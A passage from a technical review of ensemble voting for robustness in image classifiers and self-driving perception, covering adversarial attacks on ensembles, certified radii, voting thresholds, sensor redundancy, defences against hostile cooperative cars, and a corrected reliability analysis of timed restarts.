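TRS adds two penalties to the ordinary loss for every pair of members. The first is the absolute value of the similarity between their gradients. Without the absolute value, training would push the gradients in opposite directions, which makes the two models contradict each other. The second is the combined length of the two gradients, measured at the point near each training picture where a search finds them longest. The table gives accuracy on handwritten digits under a 50-step white-box attack.

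| Training method | Per-pixel limit 0.10 | Per-pixel limit 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Diversity Promoting | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| Kariyappa and Qureshi's method | 4.1% | 0.6% |
| Gradient similarity penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Similarity penalty, plus gradient length at the picture itself | 73.4% | 30.2% |
| Full TRS | 93.0% | 85.1% |

Separating the gradients without smoothing the models gave no protection. But the comparison did not include smoothing alone, so it doesn't show how much the diversity adds. The proof also limits the distance between the original and altered inputs, while these attacks limited the change to each pixel. Colour photographs were harder to protect than digits. On CIFAR-10, TRS kept 50.5 percent accuracy at a limit of 0.01 and 15.1 percent at 0.02.

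### Low transfer is not enough

Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, found that an ensemble can be easier to fool than another even when attacks transfer less between its members. Their method trains every member on pictures altered to fool it. If a picture made to fool one member also fools a second, the second learns to spread its scores evenly so that the first member's scores decide the result. If the picture does not fool the second member, that member trains on it with the correct label.

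They compared this method with Adaptive Diversity Promoting, using two members whose scores the voter averages. The table gives percentages of CIFAR-10 pictures under a 20-step white-box attack with a per-pixel limit of about 0.03. In every row except the first, the attack targets the pair.

| | Adaptive Diversity Promoting | Bui and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Each member right when attacked directly | 31.0% and 33.1% | 41.7% and 41.4% |
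| Both members right | 25.7% | 39.9% |
| Only one member right | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| Both members wrong | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Average of the two right | 42.9% | 45.5% |

Bui and colleagues measure transfer by how much more accurate each member is on pictures made to fool the other than on pictures made to fool itself. The differences for the two members added up to 59.3 points with Adaptive Diversity Promoting and 33.7 with Bui and colleagues' method. Alterations therefore transferred less between the members of the Adaptive Diversity Promoting pair, but that pair was less accurate under attack. Its members were easier to fool individually, and the average of their scores was often wrong even when one of them was right.

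These gains are small for the computation they require. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, a single network trained on altered pictures kept 16.1 percent accuracy. Three such networks trained together as one model kept 18.4 percent, and three networks trained with the new method kept 20.8 percent. A single network about three times as large would require the same computation as the three networks and might close some of the gap.

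### Attacks on the whole vote

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an *adaptive attack* as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it. Against a vote, the attacker searches for one alteration that fools enough members to change the result, instead of fooling one member and hoping the same alteration fools the others. A fair test also tries several attacks on each picture and counts a success if any of them works, because each attack's overall success rate can miss pictures that only one attack causes to be misclassified.

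*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested this against a group of handwritten-digit classifiers that another team had designed to disagree on altered pictures. One network could name any digit, and twenty specialists could each name only some of them. Eleven networks could vote for each digit, the general one and ten specialists. The designers expected an altered picture to split these votes, which would expose the alteration.

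He and colleagues chose a wrong digit at random, added up the losses of all the networks that could name it, and altered the picture until all of them named it. This worked on every picture they tried. On average, the alteration was 81 percent larger than the one needed to fool a single network, but still hard to notice. The eleven networks then agreed on the attacker's label, so the voter had no disagreement to detect.

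They also combined three separately designed detectors of altered pictures, raising an alarm if any one of them reacted. Alterations made to evade either of two detectors evaded the third more than 90 percent of the time, but those made to evade the third evaded the others only about 20 percent of the time. An attack aimed at all three detectors together still got past them, and the average alteration only had to grow to 0.18, from 0.11 with no detectors. A low transfer rate therefore shows that alterations made for one model seldom fool another by accident, but an alteration that fools both may still exist.

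Three years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, retested thirteen published defences and defeated all of them. Three were ensembles. The table gives their accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 pictures, with the per-pixel limit in brackets.

| Ensemble defence | How the members differ | Accuracy originally reported | Accuracy in the retest |
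|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Each learns a slightly different task | 57% (0.031) | under 5% (0.031) |
| Adaptive Diversity Promoting | They spread their scores over different wrong labels | 48.4% (0.01) | 0% (0.01) |
| EMPIR | They store numbers with different precision | 13.5% (0.1) | 1.5% (0.031) |

The retest of EMPIR allowed the attacker a much smaller alteration than the original test did, so the new attack was stronger than the difference in that row suggests. EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' scores and ran an ordinary 100-step attack on the average. They had expected to need a better attack, since fooling two of the three networks would have been enough.

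The original test of Adaptive Diversity Promoting stopped its attacks after ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48 to 26 percent, running 250 steps lowered it to 10 percent, and making three attempts per picture lowered it to 7 percent. A different kind of attack, which starts from a heavily altered picture and moves back towards the original, lowered it to zero. The codes had looked strong because their implementation made the gradients numerically unstable, which caused the earlier attack to miss alterations that worked.

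Bui and colleagues object to the attack that moves back towards the original, because its starting pictures were altered far more than the defence was meant to handle. However, the ordinary attack had already lowered accuracy to 7 percent within the stated limit, so the objection affects only the further drop below 7 percent.

These experiments are now history, and they used small networks and small pictures. They still set a standard that newer claims should meet.

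*ATHENA* (2020) proposes much larger groups, arguing that two or three weak defences are unlikely to stop every attack but many diverse ones can complement each other. Each member learns from pictures transformed in a different way, and a rule such as majority voting combines their answers. This could help against an attacker who doesn't know the transformations. An attacker who does know them can include them all in the search for an altered input, as He and colleagues did with smaller groups. Adding members increases the computation this search needs, but does not by itself rule out the attack.

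### Certificates for altered pictures

Accuracy measured under attack is optimistic, because a stronger attack may exist. A *certified radius* is more reliable. It is a size of alteration below which the output provably cannot change.

The simplest way to certify a vote is to count the members guaranteed to stay correct. Suppose three members label the original input correctly and have certified radii of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. Any alteration smaller than 0.10 leaves at least two of them correct, so the majority vote has a certified radius of at least 0.10. For an odd number of members, this method gives the vote the median of the members' radii. It protects the vote against a few weak members, but the radius it certifies can never exceed that of the strongest member.

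The count can also allow for hijacked members. If up to f of the n members may be compromised and nobody knows which, more than n/2 + f members must have a certificate for the picture. With seven members and two attackers, six must be certified, so that at least four, a majority, are both healthy and unaffected by the alteration.

A proof can certify a vote to a larger radius than any single member's only if it considers the members together. In the simplified case with gradients at right angles, each of three members has a radius of 1, but their majority has a radius of 1.41 because no shorter alteration fools two at once. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, apply this idea to ensembles that average their members' scores. Because averaging is linear, they can treat the ensemble as one large network and use an existing method to bound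 its output under every permitted alteration. The bounds are conservative, so some safe pictures get no certificate.

They trained specialists to resist particular changes, such as one that protects only pictures of even digits and another that protects only odd ones. A single general model was certified on 72.7 percent of handwritten digits. Averaging two specialists raised this to 78.1 percent, and averaging ten raised it to 85.6 percent. The specialists were weak individually, and the one for even digits was certified on only 38.0 percent of all digits. This result is an exception to what Bui and colleagues suggest, which is that an ensemble can withstand a white-box attack only if its members withstand direct attacks. Members with many weaknesses can protect each other if training deliberately keeps those weaknesses different.

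A certificate for the average also rules out unanimous agreement on a wrong label, because the right label can have the higher average only if at least one member scores it above the wrong one. The majority can still be wrong. Jonas and Evans found that counting individually certified members was almost useless for majority votes in large groups, probably because only a few specialists protect any given digit.

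*Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) chooses each member's weight to raise the guaranteed lead of the right label. With three to five members, this certified more pictures than a single base model on digits and CIFAR-10. The gain doesn't seem to come only from size, because the CIFAR-10 models took up 10 megabytes in total and still beat a single 40-megabyte network, which failed to certify 78.2 percent of pictures. If the members share an architecture, the best weights are nearly equal and the method becomes an ordinary average.

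*Randomised smoothing* takes a vote over many copies of one picture, each with different random noise. As *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) recounts, Lecuyer and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues proved guarantees for it in 2019. If a classifier gives the right label to a share p of the noisy copies, and p is above one half, the certified distance is

σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In practice, p comes from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a stated probability.

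An ensemble can replace the single classifier. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that each of three members is right on 80 percent of the noisy copies, which gives each a certified radius of 0.42. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right on 89.6 percent of the copies and has a radius of 0.63. If they err on the same copies, the radius stays at 0.42. The vote therefore has a larger certified radius than its members when it is more accurate than they are on noisy pictures, which again depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

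A better attack of the same size can invalidate a test result but not a correct certificate. However, a certificate covers only the kind of alteration considered in its proof. A sticker changes a few pixels, usually by more than the per-pixel limits in these studies, so their certificates usually don't apply to it.

### Choosing a member at random

A *randomised ensemble* picks one member at random for each input and uses that member's label. The attacker can know every member but not which one the ensemble will pick, so an alteration that fools one of three equally likely members succeeds only a third of the time.

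*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives limits on how much choosing a member at random can help. A randomised ensemble can't be easier to fool than its worst member, so if all members are equally robust, the random choice does no harm and may help. How much it helps depends on how far the members share weaknesses. Suppose an attacker can fool each of three members on 60 percent of pictures. If the same alterations fool all three, the random choice also fails on 60 percent. If no alteration fools more than one, the failure rate can be as low as 20 percent. A randomised ensemble can still be worse than its best member. With two members, random choice can beat the more robust one only if the other's failure rate under attack is less than double that of the more robust one.

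*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* cites a theoretical result by Pinot and colleagues that some randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one against deterministic attacks. But it then presents an attack designed for randomised ensembles and concludes that their measured gains had given a false sense of security, because the usual attacks were too weak. Attacks that follow the average of the members' gradients can fail even when each member is easy to fool alone. If two members have opposite gradients, the average is zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

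A majority vote works better than choosing a member at random when the members' weaknesses don't overlap. If no alteration fools more than one of three members, the vote is always right on pictures that all three originally labeled correctly, while a random choice can fail a third of the time. If some alteration leads two members to the same wrong label, the vote always fails on it and the random choice fails two thirds of the time. Random choice also lacks the vote's protection against hijacking, because one hijacked member among five would decide a fifth of all outputs, even when the other four agree on the right label.

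## What perception systems do when their models disagree

A perception system can refuse to pass on a label when its models' votes are split. Requiring more matching votes lets fewer wrong labels through but makes the system abstain more often, so the designer has to weigh both kinds of failure.

### How many matching votes to require

Suppose the voter outputs a label only if at least q of the n members choose it, where q is more than half of n so that two labels cannot both qualify. On a particular input, f members are compromised and w healthy members are wrong. At most f + w members can vote for the same wrong label, so a wrong output is impossible if

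q ≥ f + w + 1.

The other n − f − w members vote for the right label, so the voter is certain to output it if

n − f − w ≥ q.

The rule can tolerate up to q − 1 bad votes, whether from compromised or mistaken members, without risking a wrong output, and up to n − q without risking that the right output fails to appear. These two limits add up to n − 1, so with a fixed number of members, a designer can raise one only by lowering the other.

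| Rule | Bad votes that cannot cause a wrong output | Bad votes that cannot block the right output |
|---|---|---|
| Two out of two | 1 | 0 |
| Two out of three | 1 | 1 |
| Three out of three | 2 | 0 |
| Three out of five | 2 | 2 |
| Four out of five | 3 | 1 |

A two-out-of-two voter can detect one bad vote but cannot mask it. With a third member, a two-out-of-three voter can mask it. Requiring all three to agree detects up to two bad votes, but one bad vote can block the output.

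Wen and colleagues' traffic-sign networks have an average error rate e of 0.063 and an error dependence d of 0.37. Two such networks are both wrong on de, or 2.3 percent, of pictures. The pair outputs a wrong label on at most that share of pictures, and on fewer if the two networks sometimes choose different wrong labels. Exactly one network is wrong on 2e(1 − d), or 7.9 percent, of pictures, so the pair abstains on at least that share. The rows for three networks assume, as before, that the third shares a mistake made by the other two with probability d.

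| Rule | Right output | Wrong output | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 93.7% | 6.3% | never |
| Two out of two | 89.7% | at most 2.3% | at least 7.9% |
| Two out of three | 94.7% | at most 5.3% | the remainder |
| Three out of three | 87.2% | at most 0.9% | at least 11.9% |

Treating disagreement with the second network as an alarm exposes at least 63 percent (1 − d) of the first network's mistakes. About half of the alarms are false, because the second network is equally likely to be the one that is wrong. Disagreement can also be rare because both networks fail on the same pictures. If their errors were independent, they would disagree more often, on 11.8 percent of pictures, but both would be wrong on only 0.4 percent.

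If a voting rule requires unanimity, as two-out-of-two voting does, one compromised member can make the system abstain on every input by always disagreeing with the others. Under two-out-of-three voting, a compromised member can block the output only when the two healthy members disagree. If a car makes an emergency stop whenever its classifiers abstain, an attacker who controls one member of a pair can stop the car at will, and the votes alone don't show which member to remove.

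### Choosing a second opinion

In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) tested two-out-of-two voting on 10,000 handwritten digits. Most classifiers have no output for "don't know", so every mistake comes out as a definite label, which Doran and Reif count as a dangerous failure. A vote between two networks adds an "undecided" output for when they disagree.

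When Doran and Reif showed a network the same picture 10,000 times, it gave the same result every time, so an identical partner would not have exposed its mistakes. They therefore paired networks that differed in their design or in how many bits they used to store values. The table, derived from their percentages, shows the results of pairing a convolutional network that made 42 errors alone.

| Partner | Partner's own errors | Wrong outputs of the pair | Undecided | Errors caught | Right answers lost |
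|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 151 | 17 | 152 | 25 | 127 |
| Convolutional, slightly more precise | 49 | 21 | 46 | 21 | 25 |
| Convolutional, most precise | 39 | 24 | 30 | 18 | 12 |

The fully connected network differed most from the original and caught the most errors, but it lost five right answers for each error caught. The most precise partner caught seven fewer errors and lost less than one right answer per error caught. A designer who looked only at wrong outputs would choose the fully connected network, which might be a poor fit for a car that has to act on every picture.

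Two fully connected networks made a worse pair. Separately, they made 160 and 151 errors, and on 112 digits they gave the same wrong label. Doran and Reif also tried adding two convolutional networks' scores instead of requiring their labels to match. The best such pair labeled 99.66 percent of digits correctly, slightly better than either network alone. But it never abstained, so it output 34 wrong labels, compared with 25 when the same two networks had to agree.

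### Abstaining without losing so many right answers

Requiring unanimity loses many more correct answers when the members are weak. In *Efficient and Dependable Deep Learning Systems*, Latifi (2023) trained up to 30 copies of a small network from different random starting points and tested them on CIFAR-10 images. A single copy was right 74.7 percent of the time. A majority vote mislabeled about 20 percent of images, however many copies took part. Requiring unanimity reduced wrong labels to 1 percent of images, but it also reduced correct labels to 40.4 percent, and the system abstained on more than half of the images.

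Latifi, Zamirai and Mahlke (2020), in *PolygraphMR*, looked for a rule with smaller drawbacks. Each member trains on images processed in a different way, such as by flipping them or adjusting their contrast. A vote counts only if the member's score for its label exceeds a threshold, and the system abstains unless a label gets a minimum number of such votes. The designer tries many combinations of score threshold and vote minimum on test images and picks one with an acceptable balance of wrong outputs and abstentions.

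Latifi compared the resulting systems with single networks on six combinations of network and image dataset, choosing thresholds that kept the share of correct outputs unchanged. This is possible because the vote corrects some mistakes, which makes up for the correct answers it withholds. Systems with four members produced 40.8 percent fewer wrong outputs on average, and those with six produced 48.2 percent fewer. With the small CIFAR-10 network, the four-member system was wrong on about 16 percent of images and abstained on 9 percent.

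On CIFAR-10, six members trained on differently processed versions of the images exposed more errors than a hundred copies trained on the same version when both groups used the same kind of threshold rule.

A single network could instead abstain whenever its own score is low, which would take much less computation. But Latifi found that six well-known networks each gave a wrong label with a score above 60 percent on nearly a tenth of the ImageNet pictures. Rescaling the scores to match the networks' accuracy more closely didn't help, because it changed the threshold needed for a given result but not how many right answers were lost.

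Four networks require about four times the computation of one. PolygraphMR reduces this by storing numbers less precisely and by first running only the minimum number of networks the voting rule requires. It runs the others only if the first ones don't settle the result. Most pictures needed just two networks, and the average delay and energy use fell to about 1.9 times those of a single network. In this configuration, the system detected 33.5 percent of the errors. The saving is smallest on difficult pictures, which may need all four networks, so a car's designer has to plan for the longest delay as well as the average.

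### When two object detectors agree

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a size and a label. Before counting votes, the voter must match the boxes that refer to the same object. A common measure of overlap is *intersection over union*, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A matching algorithm then pairs the boxes to maximize their total overlap.

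Suppose two detectors each draw a box 4 metres long and 2 metres wide around a car, seen from above, but one box is a metre further forward. The boxes share 6 square metres and together cover 10, so their overlap score is 0.6. The detectors count as agreeing if the voter's threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7. For a pedestrian in a box half a metre square, an offset of 25 centimetres lowers the score to 0.33. Using one threshold for all objects can therefore make detectors appear to disagree about small objects that both have found.

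With three detectors, pairwise matches may be inconsistent. If a third detector puts its box another metre forward, then at a threshold of 0.5 the first box matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third score only 0.33. The voter needs a rule for whether to count these as three votes for one object.

Detectors can also disagree about whether anything is there. A missing box amounts to a vote for "no object", and it looks the same whether the area is empty or the detector missed a pedestrian. Latifi reports that leading detectors completely missed nearly 40 percent of objects in an analysis.

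It can be safer for a perception system to vote on whether an object is present before voting on its label. If one detector reports a pedestrian, another reports a cyclist in the same place and a third reports nothing, no label has two votes. But two of the three detectors have found an obstacle, which is enough reason to brake.

### When one dissenting vote should win

Giving each module an equal vote is a poor fit when some errors do more harm than others. In an example from *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, four modules classify an object as a plastic bag and one classifies it as a person. The decision to drive on should depend on both the vote count and how bad it would be if the single module were right.

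Suppose hitting a person is R times as bad as braking for a bag. Braking is then better whenever the probability of a person exceeds 1/(1 + R). If R is 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1 percent.

To estimate that probability, suppose one in ten such objects is a person, and each module recognises 90 percent of people and mistakes 5 percent of bags for people. If the modules err independently, a 4–1 vote for a bag means the probability that the object is a person is about 0.02 percent, so the car can drive on. Suppose instead that the four modules that see a bag all use cameras and the fifth uses lidar. If a shared problem, such as darkness, makes all four camera modules miss an extra 1 percent of people at once, the probability rises to 2.4 percent and the car should brake. The same 4–1 vote is much weaker evidence of a bag when the four camera modules can fail together.

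A simpler alternative is to brake whenever any one detector reports a credible obstacle. Suppose three detectors, with independent errors, each miss 1 percent of real obstacles and report a phantom obstacle in 1 percent of empty scenes. If any one can trigger the brakes, the car misses one obstacle in a million but brakes in 3 percent of empty scenes. If two must agree, both rates are 0.03 percent. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, which reports on a 2025 talk by Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, gives the same threefold increase in unnecessary braking for three sensors.

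If any single detector can brake the car, one compromised detector can stop it at will. Requiring two detections prevents this, but with three detectors, the car won't brake for an obstacle if the compromised detector reports nothing and one healthy detector misses it. With four detectors, the two remaining healthy ones can still trigger the brakes. The threshold doesn't need to be a majority because only braking requires votes, and the car drives on by default.

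Some outputs are hard to vote on because two good systems may report slightly different positions for a lane, and neither is simply wrong. Mobileye proposes a three-system arrangement called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The Primary and the Fallback each predict where the lane is, and the Guardian checks whether the Primary's prediction is valid. If it is, the car uses that prediction. Otherwise, it uses the Fallback's.

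Mobileye states that if each system fails independently with probability at most ε, the combined error is of order ε², as in a majority vote. Going through the cases gives an exact result when all three fail with probability ε. The arrangement fails if the Guardian accepts a wrong prediction from the Primary. It also fails if the car switches to the Fallback, rightly or wrongly, and the Fallback is wrong. These cases amount to any two of the three failing, with probability

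3ε² − 2ε³,

exactly as in a two-out-of-three vote. The designer no longer needs to define when two lane positions match, but still has to prevent shared mistakes. A Guardian with the same blind spot as the Primary will approve the wrong lane.

### Separate camera and radar-lidar channels

Using different kinds of sensors can reduce shared blind spots, but adding them to a car doesn't automatically create separate votes. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* contrasts two designs. In a complementary design, cameras, radar and lidar each sense certain things, and the system combines their data into a single model of the surroundings. In Mobileye's design, one channel uses only cameras and the other uses only radar and lidar, and each must sense enough to build a complete model on its own.

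According to Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy*, the company applies its driving-safety rules to each model separately. It ran two fleets of development cars, one with only cameras and the other with only radar and lidar, to ensure that each channel could drive by itself. In the combined car, the camera channel is primary and the radar and lidar channel is the backup.

Mobileye believes that this design leads to a longer average time between failures. It counts a perception error as a failure only if the error inevitably leads to a crash. Suppose each channel makes such an error in one of every 10,000 hours of driving. If the errors are independent, both channels fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. If 1 percent of one channel's errors coincide with an error in the other, both fail in the same hour once in a million hours, a hundred times as often.

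Testing the channels in separate fleets shows how often each one fails, but not how often both fail in the same scene. Measuring that requires both channels to observe the same roads at the same time, which became possible when Mobileye put them in one car. The calculation also assumes that one working channel is enough to prevent a crash. For a missed obstacle, that is true only if either channel can trigger the brakes alone, which brings back the problem of unnecessary braking. If the car brakes only when both channels agree, a miss by either one is enough to cause a crash.

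### Checking a learned detector with a simpler method

A second channel can be limited to part of the perception task. In *Synergistic Redundancy* (2022), Bansal, Yu and colleagues use one that detects obstacles without identifying them. They argue that detectors trained to do both can fail to detect an obstacle because they have trouble classifying it. They cite the example of a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving test car hit a pedestrian.

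Their main system is Apollo 5.0, Baidu's self-driving software, which relies on learned models. Beside it runs Depth Clustering, a geometric method that groups lidar measurements into obstacles without any learning. Its logic is simple enough to analyse, and earlier work by the same group established when it is certain to detect an obstacle. With their simulated lidar, the condition is

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034,

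where y is the obstacle's height and x is its distance, both in metres. The method may also detect obstacles further away, but without a guarantee.

This range determines the car's safe speed. The back of a sedan is about 0.75 metres high, so its guaranteed range is 21.2 metres. Allowing for a 10-centimetre margin, a delay of 0.01 seconds and braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, the car can stop in time from 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres per hour. For an object 30 centimetres high, the guaranteed range is only 9 metres, and the safe speed falls to about 41 kilometres per hour.

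When Depth Clustering finds an obstacle that Apollo has missed, the checker calculates whether the car could hit it. If so, the car brakes; otherwise, the checker only passes the information to Apollo. An obstacle that only Apollo has found doesn't count as a fault, and Apollo handles it as usual. One detection is enough for the car to respond, and Apollo can't outvote Depth Clustering, the simpler method. In simulator trials with missed obstacles, the system braked as safely as an ideal emergency stop at speeds below the limit.

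The guarantee covers missed obstacles but not false alarms, which can cause unnecessary braking. Bansal and colleagues treat this as a performance problem rather than a safety problem, although a sudden stop could be dangerous with another car close behind. They also exclude deliberate attacks on the lidar and obstacles too narrow for its beams to hit. Fog weakens the beams, so the car has to slow down to keep its stopping distance within the guaranteed range. Their rule of thumb is a third of the usual safe speed in haze and a tenth in dense fog.

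The checker also does nothing if Apollo detects the obstacle but steers badly. It compares only what the two methods detect, because it can't determine whether a different path would be safer.

### Cars that share what they sense

Cars can also share sensor information, so that one car can learn of a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry from another that has a better view. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) studies cars that exchange *feature maps*, the intermediate values a network computes from a lidar scan. The receiving car averages these maps with its own and detects objects from the result. A hostile sender can cause many false or missing detections by making small changes to its map.

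The test used a receiving car and five senders in one simulated scene of 100 frames. It measured *average precision*, a score that reflects both missed objects and false detections and has a maximum of 100. The receiving car scored 63.5 alone and 81.3 with five honest senders. With one hostile sender and no defence, it scored 39.7, which is worse than ignoring the other cars.

Their defence, ROBOSAC, works in four steps:

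1. The car detects objects using only its own data.
2. It picks s senders at random and detects objects again with their maps included.
3. It matches the boxes from the two results. If they are similar enough, it accepts the joint result.
4. Otherwise, it tries another random group. After N failed tries, it uses its own result.

If a share η of the senders is hostile, Li and colleagues calculate the chance of drawing at least one group without an attacker as

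1 − [1 − (1 − η)ˢ]ᴺ.

With η = 0.2 and groups of three, a group is free of attackers with probability 0.512, so seven tries give a 99 percent chance of finding one. However, the formula treats each sender in a group as an independent draw. With exactly one attacker among five senders, only four of the ten possible groups of three are free of attackers, so a 99 percent chance takes ten tries. For groups of four, it takes 21 tries instead of the formula's nine. The measurements support this correction, since with groups of four the car found an acceptable group within nine tries on only 89 percent of frames.

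More tries also take time. Each joint detection took 27 milliseconds and scans arrived every 200 milliseconds, so ten tries would not fit between two scans. The car usually needed far fewer. With groups of three and at most seven tries, the car scored 77.3, close to the 78.0 it reached with three senders known to be honest. If the same cars stay together, it can also keep a record of which senders passed and skip most of the later checks.

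ROBOSAC doesn't depend on recognising a particular attack. Li and colleagues compared it with a network trained to resist one type of altered map. That network scored 75.6 against the attack it had trained on but only 43.2 against a different one. ROBOSAC scored 77.9 and 74.5 against the same two attacks.

The method also works without an honest majority, because the car compares each group with its own perception instead of counting votes among the senders. When four of the five senders were hostile and the car tested one sender at a time, it found an acceptable one within 21 tries on every frame. The method does require the car's own sensors and software to be trustworthy.

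The comparison can also mistake useful shared information for an attack. If only another car can see a pedestrian, the joint result differs from the receiving car's own, just as it would with a false detection. The similarity test therefore has to allow some differences, which can let an attacker add or remove a single object. Li and colleagues assume that attacks cause large changes in the output, and acknowledge that a subtler but still dangerous attack could pass the test.

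## Keeping a healthy majority in a driving system

A vote that tolerates a fixed number of compromised members gives no lasting protection against an attacker who keeps taking over more. Suppose an attacker takes over a car's classifiers one at a time and needs 25 minutes on average for each. A three-member vote loses its healthy majority at the second takeover, after 50 minutes on average. A five-member vote loses it at the third, after 75 minutes. If takeovers occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of losing the majority within an hour is 69 percent with three members and 43 percent with five.

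Adding members only delays the loss of a healthy majority. To keep that majority for a whole drive, the system has to restore members about as fast as the attacker takes them over.

### Restarts on a timer

Wen and colleagues combine three members with a voter and a restart mechanism, and they assume that the voter and the restart mechanism never fail. In their model, a healthy member first becomes compromised, meaning it still answers but is wrong more often, and may later become non-functional, meaning it stops answering.

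The system restarts a silent member as soon as it detects the silence. It also restarts a randomly chosen working member at fixed intervals, to reach compromised members that keep answering. Only one member restarts at a time, and silent members go first.

The voting rule depends on how many members are working:

- With three, the voter outputs a result if at least two match.
- With two, both must match, or the voter skips the output.
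- With one, the voter uses that member's output.

The last rule keeps the car from losing all perception output, but it lets a compromised member determine that output alone while the other two produce none. Restarts are assumed to take half a second, so this should rarely last long.

A restart clears corrupted memory and removes an intruder, but the attacker can return through the same vulnerability. Wen and colleagues suggest loading a different model or software framework at each restart. They also argue that randomising the layout of a program's memory forces the attacker to adapt the exploit after every restart. Restarting does not fix outdated training. In a keynote talk, Machida (2025) treats retraining as a separate kind of maintenance, needed because models lose accuracy as their inputs drift away from their training data.

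Restarting members in rotation limits how long a compromised one can stay in the vote, which choosing members at random does not. With n members and a restart every T seconds, each member restarts once every nT seconds. If the attacker needs at least τ seconds between takeovers, the number of members compromised at once can't exceed nT/τ, rounded up. For example, if one of three members restarts every 100 seconds, an attacker who needs at least 300 seconds per takeover can never compromise a majority. The designer then has to limit the number of faulty members, f, only within one cycle of restarts, instead of over the whole drive. An attacker whose exploit works on all the members at once can still take the majority immediately.

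### How much restarts help in the model

To estimate the benefit, Wen and colleagues used the healthy and damaged versions of their three traffic-sign networks. They damaged the networks through *fault injection*, which means deliberately introducing errors to see how a system copes. The damage raised the average error rate from 0.063 to 0.240.

They assumed that takeovers happen every 1,523 seconds on average, that a compromised member takes the same average time to crash, and that a timed restart occurs every 300 seconds. The 1,523-second figure comes from research on ordinary perception faults in automated vehicles, so it is weak evidence of how fast a real attacker would work.

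Wen and colleagues use a *Petri net*, a diagram in which tokens move between states, to calculate the share of time the system spends in each state. They multiply each share by the system's reliability in that state (the probability that it does not output an error) and add the results.

Without timed restarts, takeovers and crashes occur at equal rates in this model. The three-member system therefore spends about a quarter of its time with each possible number of compromised members, from zero to three, and has a healthy majority only half of the time. In the model, restarts every 300 seconds raise this to about 95 percent.

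### An error in the reliability functions

The published reliabilities are clearly anomalous, because three compromised members score 92.7 percent while two healthy members and one compromised member score only 88.2 percent. The table gives the reliabilities as published and after correcting the functions for three healthy members and for three compromised members.

| Healthy | Compromised | Silent | Published reliability | Corrected reliability |
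|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 98.9% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 92.7% | 79.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 76.0% | 76.0% |

The cause is the misplaced bracket in the formula for shared mistakes. Wen and colleagues print the failure rate as [3de(1 − d) + d²]e instead of 3de(1 − d) + d²e, which multiplies the first term by the error rate twice. This lowers the calculated failure rate from 5.3 to 1.1 percent for three healthy members and from 20.1 to 7.3 percent for three compromised ones.

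Both available versions of the study contain this mistake. The preprint by Wen and colleagues gives the error dependence d as 0.444, while the later text gives 0.370. Both list the same reliabilities for every state, and these values are consistent only with d = 0.370.

The functions for mixed groups have a smaller problem. They use the members' average error rate where the cited formula uses d. As a result, even if a "compromised" member were exactly as accurate as a healthy one, a group with two healthy members and one compromised member would score 93.3 percent instead of the 94.7 percent that three healthy members score. Using d throughout raises the score from 88.2 to 90.6 percent with one compromised member and from 81.6 to 84.0 percent with two.

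The next table shows how the main correction affects whole systems. The last column gives the share of inputs that each system labels correctly, which follows from the same assumptions.

| Members | Timed restarts | Published reliability | Corrected reliability | Right output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | 84.8% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| One | Yes | 92.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Two | No | 94.4% | 94.4% | about 75% |
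| Two | Yes | 96.7% | 96.7% | about 86% |
| Three | No | 90.3% | about 86% | about 86% |
| Three | Yes | 95.3% | about 92.5% | about 92.5% |

The two-member system still ranks first, the three-member system second and the single network last, but three members are now barely better than one. In this model, most of the benefit comes from the restarts and little from the vote. Timed restarts improve a single network by about seven points, while adding two more networks to a system with restarts improves it by only half a point. Correcting the functions for mixed groups as well would raise this last gain to about one point.

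The mistake also explains a strange result in the published analysis. For three members without timed restarts, reliability first falls as the average time to takeover rises from 100 to 1,000 seconds, so a faster attacker seems to make the system more reliable. This happens because a fast attacker keeps all three members compromised most of the time, and the faulty function assigns that state a reliability of 92.7 percent. Wen and colleagues suggest that the cause is members being compromised quickly and staying compromised for a long time, which does happen in the model but should lower reliability. With the corrected function, reliability rises steadily as takeovers become slower.

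### Why two members beat three

The two-member system ranks first only because the model counts a skipped output as a success. Both members of a pair must be wrong to cause an error, whereas any two of three members can cause one. A pair with one healthy and one compromised member outputs the right label on about 75 percent of pictures, skips 19 percent and is wrong on 6 percent. Its reliability in the model is therefore 94 percent.

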